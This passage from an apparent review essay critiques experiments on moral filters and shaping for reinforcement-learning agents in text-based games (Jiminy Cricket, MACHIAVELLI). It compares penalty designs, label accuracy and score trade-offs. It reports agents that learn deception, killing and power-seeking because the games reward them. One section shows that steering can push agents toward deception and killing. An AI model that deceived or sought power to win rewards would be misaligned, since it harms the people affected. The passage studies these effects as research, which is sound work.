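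A bigger reservation is that the agents completed under 4% of what was left of each game. The human walkthroughs avoid most unnecessary harm and still average 14.12, because many of the games can't be finished without harm. (*Deadline* can, and its walkthroughs contain no harm to others.) An agent that makes so little progress seldom reaches the scenes where wrongdoing is rewarded. The result shows that a filter removes a good deal of pointless harm with little loss of performance. An agent good enough to finish the games would more often have to choose between avoiding harm and making progress, so a ban might reduce its performance much more.

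The same caution applies to immorality per 1% completed, where the oracle agent scores 0.04 and the human expert 0.14 (lower is better). The human figure covers whole games, including the wrongs needed to finish them. The agents earned most of their points early in each episode but went on doing harm at a steady rate, so shorter episodes would improve the ratio even without a moral score. Hendrycks and colleagues checked for this by cutting the episodes off at every possible length, and the filtered agent had the better trade-off between points and harm at each one.

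The filter's effect depends heavily on the accuracy of its labels. With the same λ and learner, the oracle's correct labels reduced immorality to 0.13, and the classifier achieved about 41% of that reduction. More than half of the remaining harm came from *Witness*, *Border Zone* and *Hitchhiker*. The oracle uses the same annotations that the benchmark uses to score the agent, so 0.13 is close to the best this filter could do on this measure, and no designer without annotations can expect to match it.

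### Other versions of the penalty

Hendrycks and colleagues also varied the source of the score and the place where it acts:

| Version | Source of score | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract λ from flagged actions | classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Subtract λ × raw score | classifier | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Subtract λ from flagged actions | utility model | 2.44 | 3.96% |
| Reward penalty, p = 0.5 | classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
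| Reward penalty, p = 0.5 | oracle | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Subtract λ from flagged actions | oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Using the raw score gave worse results on both measures. The paper attributes this to noise, but the penalties were also smaller on average, since an action with a score of 0.6 is penalized by 6 instead of 10.

The utility model, which judges how pleasant a scenario is, allowed more harm overall than the moral classifier but was better at preventing the worst acts. Immorality from grade 3 acts was 0.040 with the utility model and 0.054 with the classifier. The paper reports this as a 34% cut, but these figures give 26%. As with the 64%, dividing the difference by the lower figure gives roughly the published percentage, which supports the earlier guess. Grade 3 acts were so rare that a few of them could account for the difference between the models.

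### Why the reward comparison is not a fair test

Reward shaping was less effective than policy shaping in the paper's experiments. With the classifier, the figures were 2.15 for reward shaping and 1.90 for policy shaping, and with the oracle they were 1.26 and 0.13. However, the reward penalty was 0.5 while the penalty at the moment of choice was 10, so these results may not be direct evidence for keeping the moral score out of the reward.

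Under CALM's softmax sampling, an action whose value falls by 0.5 keeps about 61% of its odds, while one whose value falls by 10 keeps almost none. The comparison therefore reflects both the size of the penalty and where it is applied.

These results are more informative about the labels than about where the penalty is applied. With correct labels, even the small reward penalty left less harm (1.26) than the much larger selection penalty did with the classifier (1.90). A fair test of where to apply the penalty would try several penalty sizes in both places with the same labels, then compare completion at equal immorality. It would also need to rule out shaped values leaking into the update target.

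### MACHIAVELLI and shaping during training

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark came with a Q-learning agent that has an "artificial conscience", meaning moral penalties are applied to its values while it learns. Mujtaba and colleagues retrained this agent and compared it with their own method and with an ordinary agent that learned from game reward alone.

The researchers dropped two of the benchmark's 30 test games, which had more than 2,000 scenes each, to save training time. They then chose ten games that evenly covered all ten of the wrongs they studied. Each agent trained on one game for 50,000 steps and then played it ten times. The researchers scaled points by the total available in each game, and violations so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

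| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on reward alone | 29.67 | 162.1 | 163.7 |
| Shaped during training | 27.65 | 105.7 | 106.3 |
| Mixed after training, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 103.1 |
| Mixed after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 |
| Mixed after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 |
| Random choice | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, minimising wrongs | 13.1 | 82.3 | 89.4 |

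The agent trained on reward alone committed 62% more violations than an agent choosing actions at random, because learning to score in these games also meant learning to commit violations. The agent shaped during training scored about 2 points (7%) lower than the reward-only agent but committed only 6% more violations than random. No other agent in the table came close to that score with so few violations.

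The averages come from only a few games, and scores vary widely between them. For the reward-only agent, the killing score averaged 162 with a standard deviation of 190 across games, and trespassing averaged 197 with a standard deviation of 325. Scores can't be negative, so a few games must have had very high values. Scaling scores relative to random play makes this more likely, because an agent can get a very high score in a game where that wrong is rare under random play.

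### Mixing the moral score in after training

Mujtaba and colleagues built their own agents by applying the mixing rule to the reward-only agent's learned values. Each agent tries to avoid one kind of wrong, such as deception. The violation totals in the table are averages over all these agents, so 100.1 is the average total for an agent trying to avoid one kind of wrong, not all ten.

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that agents using their method behave more ethically than agents shaped during training. Their results support this for the single wrong that an agent is steering away from. At α = 0.5, all ten targeted scores were lower than the corresponding scores of the agent shaped during training. For example, deception was 78.9 against 98.4, and intending harm was 75.3 against 113.8. At α = 1, the targeted scores averaged 68.

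The case for mixing is much weaker when points also matter. Compared with the agent shaped during training, the mixed agent at α = 0.5 commits 5.6 fewer violations in total but scores 12 fewer points. At α = 0.2, the two agents' violation totals are almost equal (106.0 and 105.7), but the mixed agent scores 19.2 points while the shaped agent scores 27.65. A designer who wants both fewer violations of every kind and an agent that still plays well would do better with the one shaped during training.

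At α = 1, the agent ignores its learned values. It scored 11.9 points, about the same as random choice, with 5% fewer violations in total. Mujtaba and colleagues also prompted a small language model, LLaMA 2 7B, to play as a good and moral person. It scored 12.4 points with 97.0 violations, without any classifiers. LLaMA 2 dates from 2023 and played barely better than chance, so this result is weak evidence of what newer models would do.

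A significance test across the ten games supports most of the reductions relative to the reward-only agent, but not those in stealing, spying, trespassing and one form of power-seeking. For physical harm at α = 0.5, the paper gives 85 in its main results but 104 in its significance analysis. The lower number fits the results for neighbouring values of α, which are 89.8 at 0.4 and 81.8 at 0.6.

### Steering towards wrongdoing

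Running the method in reverse can largely undo earlier moral training. Mujtaba and colleagues took the agent shaped during training and steered it towards deception at α = 0.8. Its deception score rose from 98.4 to 162.1, above the 141.8 of the agent trained on reward alone. Steering it towards killing raised its killing score from 102.3 to 163.0, about the same as the reward-only agent's. Steering it towards stealing raised its stealing score from 104.9 to 137.3, but the reversal didn't work for unfairness at this setting.

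They also reversed the steering for the reward-only agent, and those runs reveal more about the method. The deception and killing columns come from the agents that target those wrongs.

| α | Steered | Points | All violations | Deception | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | not steered | 29.67 | 162.1 | 141.8 | 162.2 |
| 0.2 | away from wrong | 19.2 | 106.0 | 92.5 | 104.0 |
| 0.2 | towards wrong | 19.3 | 107.8 | 111.5 | 117.0 |
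| 0.8 | away from wrong | 13.0 | 96.4 | 70.6 | 74.1 |
| 0.8 | towards wrong | 14.4 | 109.8 | 158.8 | 144.4 |

At α = 0.2, steering the agent towards wrongdoing cut its total violations by a third. This was a drop of 54 points, compared with 56 points when the agent was steered away from wrongdoing. Killing fell from 162.2 to 117.0 in the agent steered towards wrongdoing, although the steering was meant to increase it.

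Most of the drop in total violations at this setting therefore has little to do with moral guidance. The reward-only agent has learned a route through each game on which it both scores points and commits violations. Any interference that diverts it from that route moves its score and violation count towards those of random play. Violations are also counted per playthrough, so a diversion that ends the game sooner lowers the count.

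The direction of steering matters for the targeted wrong, and it matters more as α rises. The two deception scores differ by 19 at α = 0.2 and by 88 at α = 0.8. This gap is better evidence that the classifiers work than the comparison with the reward-only agent is. A useful control would mix the learned policy with uniformly random choices at the same α, because any difference from this control would come from the classifier.

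Avoiding one wrong can also lead to another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to rise when deception and spying fell, and vice versa. They suggest that many scenes offer a milder wrong in place of a violent one, such as lying to a guard instead of killing him. In a smaller test, they steered agents away from two wrongs at once, using pairs drawn from deception, physical harm and non-physical harm. At α = 0.5, total violations averaged 96.8 and points averaged 14.1.

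### Why the lost points have no single explanation

Going from 29.67 points to 15.6 at α = 0.5 nearly halves the score. It is tempting to read that as the price of good conduct, but at least five things could have contributed:

- Some of the refused choices really were wrong, and the game paid for them. Mujtaba and colleagues note that some scenes require a violation to progress.
- The classifiers raise many false alarms, so the agent also turns down harmless choices that earn points.
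- Half the agent's choices take no account of reward, even when all the options are harmless.
- The learned values assume the agent will take actions that it now often refuses.
- After an unusual choice, the agent may land in scenes it rarely saw in training, where its values are poor.

Even a small amount of mixing can greatly reduce the score when points depend on a chain of choices. If a reward requires ten particular choices in a row and the agent ignores the task in one choice out of five, it makes all ten from its learned values only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. This may be why the agent already loses 59% as many points at α = 0.2 as it does at α = 1.

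The agent with the true labels has no false alarms and still scores only 13.1. But it picks choices to minimise wrongs instead of using the learned values to choose among acceptable ones, so its score doesn't isolate the other causes of lost reward. A better test would mask the choices that are truly wrong and take the highest-valued one that remains. This would remove both the false alarms and the indifference to reward, so any remaining loss would come from the ban itself, the learned values that ignore it and the unfamiliar scenes. Training a second agent with a restricted target would then show how much of that loss better planning could recover.

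### A bachelor's thesis on one game

Two theses from Delft University of Technology reused Jiminy Cricket with separate scores for the five moral foundations. Șerbănescu compared three agents on *Suspect*, the murder mystery that her group had labelled by hand. She trained the first and third for 15,000 steps but stopped the second at 5,000 because it was making no progress.

| Agent | Highest completion | Final completion | Moral total |
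|---|---|---|---|
| Task value plus moral score, weight 4 | 2.95% | 1.34% | −0.82 |
| Moral score only | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Moral score with a very large weight | 2.31% | 1.81% | 0 |

The thesis's claim that the first agent got furthest is true of its peak, but by the end of training, the agent with the near-absolute ban was ahead and had done nothing immoral.

The weight of 4 came from a search for the best balance between progress and morality, and it produces mild penalties. An attempt to kill scored −3 for care and 0 for the other foundations. Each foundation was weighted at 0.2, so the penalty was 4 × 0.2 × 3 = 2.4. At B, stealing is worth 8 more than asking, so a penalty of that size would not change the choice.

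Șerbănescu gives good reasons not to generalise from this. The player in *Suspect* is trying to solve a murder, so wrongs such as destroying evidence rarely help. A ban could easily lose an agent more points in a game that rewards theft. Each agent also played only from the start of the game, in one copy of it instead of eight, and she says the winner may have had a lucky run.

It is also unclear whether the moral score stayed out of the learned values. The method chapter says it did, and that the agent learns only from game progress. But the conclusion recommends improving the Q-learning code "to avoid wrongfully integrating the morality score into the reward function", which suggests the score may have affected learning. Her code was based on the original Jiminy Cricket code, so any error could be hers or inherited. Running the replay test with λ = 0 and λ = 20 on both versions would show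 where any error came from.

### A master's thesis with five foundations

Sagar completed the second thesis in July 2026. It covers *Zork I*, *Zork III*, *Hitchhiker*, *Cutthroats* and *Enchanter*, with the usual five starts and 10,000 training steps. The new agent, Patronus, subtracts 10 times a weighted sum of the foundation labels from each value. Sagar also retrained CALM, both without a moral score and with the original classifier, so the thesis is a partial replication of the 2021 result. The table gives vices and virtues per 1% of the game completed.

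| Agent | Completion | Vices | Vices without *Enchanter* | Virtues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, no moral score | 6.55% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| CALM with classifier | 5.00% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Patronus | 6.29% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On this measure, the original classifier brought no improvement. Its effect in 2021 was already small in these games. Averaging the published results of Hendrycks and colleagues over the same five games gives immorality of 2.46 without the classifier and 2.06 with it, a 16% reduction. Sagar's running totals of virtues minus vices show a similar improvement, ending near −2.7 without the classifier and −2.3 with it. The two studies differ on progress. In 2021 the agent with the classifier completed slightly more of these games than the agent without it (6.9% against 6.2%), but in 2026 it completed less. Because Sagar divides by completion, the lower completion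 cancels the benefit.

Patronus cut vices by about two thirds, with or without *Enchanter*. But it had a large advantage over the classifier agent, because the same labels were used to steer and grade it. The fair comparison would be with the oracle of Hendrycks and colleagues, which had the same advantage. Sagar also checked a sample of the labels and found about a fifth entirely wrong, and an agent gets a better grade for following a wrong label.

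A cut of two thirds is modest by that standard, since the 2021 oracle removed 96% of measured harm across its 25 games. The size of the penalty may partly explain the difference. With every foundation weighted at 0.2, an act labelled only as harm incurs a penalty of 10 × 0.2 = 2. Under softmax sampling, this divides the act's odds by about 7, whereas the full penalty of 10 would divide them by about 22,000. Most labels in these games were for a single foundation, so Patronus usually made wrongful acts less likely without ruling them out.

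Sagar also reports that Patronus did more good than harm, with a final moral balance of about +1.3, but this comes from the mislabelled warnings in *Enchanter*. For a related agent with the weights of American moderates, the care total was 2.65 with *Enchanter* and 0.0025 without it. Sagar points out the error and treats the reduction in vices as the more reliable result.

The political profiles changed behaviour only slightly. The liberal profile puts the most weight on care, and its agent did the least harm (0.79), compared with 0.83 for the moderate agent and 0.88 for the conservative one. The cheating scores didn't match the weights. The liberal and conservative agents tied at 0.16, and the moderate agent had 0.14. Sagar traces this to a sudden jump during training. If one jump can reverse the order, the small differences in harm could also be chance.

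### Agents that combine both routes

*Stay Moral and Explore* (Shi, 2023), also tested on Jiminy Cricket, uses moral information in learning as well as in choosing actions. Its agent combines a task policy with a moral policy to pick each action, much as policy shaping does. It also learns by imitating its own past play under an objective with a moral component. The paper reports better task performance and less immoral behaviour than earlier methods in various games. These results can't show how much of the improvement comes from the choice rule, because the agent was also trained with the moral objective.

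*Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, by Shi, Fang and colleagues, focuses on where the ethical score comes from. Their agent learns a person's values from a small amount of feedback instead of relying only on a language model's general moral judgments. That could help narrow the gap between the classifier and the oracle, which accounted for most of the avoidable harm left in the 2021 experiment.

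### What shaping during and after training can each show

When a filter is on during training, the final result combines the filter's effect on each choice with the effect of what the agent learned while it was on. Hendrycks and colleagues and both Delft theses report results of this kind. These results measure how well the whole system performs, but not whether its learned values still estimate task reward.

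Of the four experiments, only the one by Mujtaba and colleagues guarantees that the moral score doesn't affect the agent's learned values. The tradeoff is that the agent never gets the chance to find another route to its goal, and its game score may understate what an agent could earn under the same rule.

Separating the two effects takes four measurements. In the running example, with values that start at 0 and a ban that also covers exploration, the returns from A are:

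| | Tested without the filter | Tested with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the filter | 9 (goes left, steals) | 1.8 (goes left, asks) |
| Trained with the filter | 5.4 (goes right, works) | 5.4 (goes right, works) |

The top row shows the filter's effect on an agent with fixed values. The right-hand column shows what the agent gains by training with the filter on. The bottom row shows whether the agent's good behaviour depends on the filter staying on.

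Hendrycks and colleagues filled in the top-left and bottom-right cells, and Mujtaba and colleagues filled in the top row. The latter's agent shaped during training belongs in the bottom row, but its scores aren't comparable with the others because it used a different classifier, subtracted penalties instead of mixing probabilities, and targeted several kinds of harm at once. Its higher score may come from learning under the filter, the gentler rule, or both.

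The bottom-left measurement requires the least additional work of the four for anyone who has already trained an agent with a filter. It takes no further training, only a few playthroughs with λ set to 0 and learning switched off.
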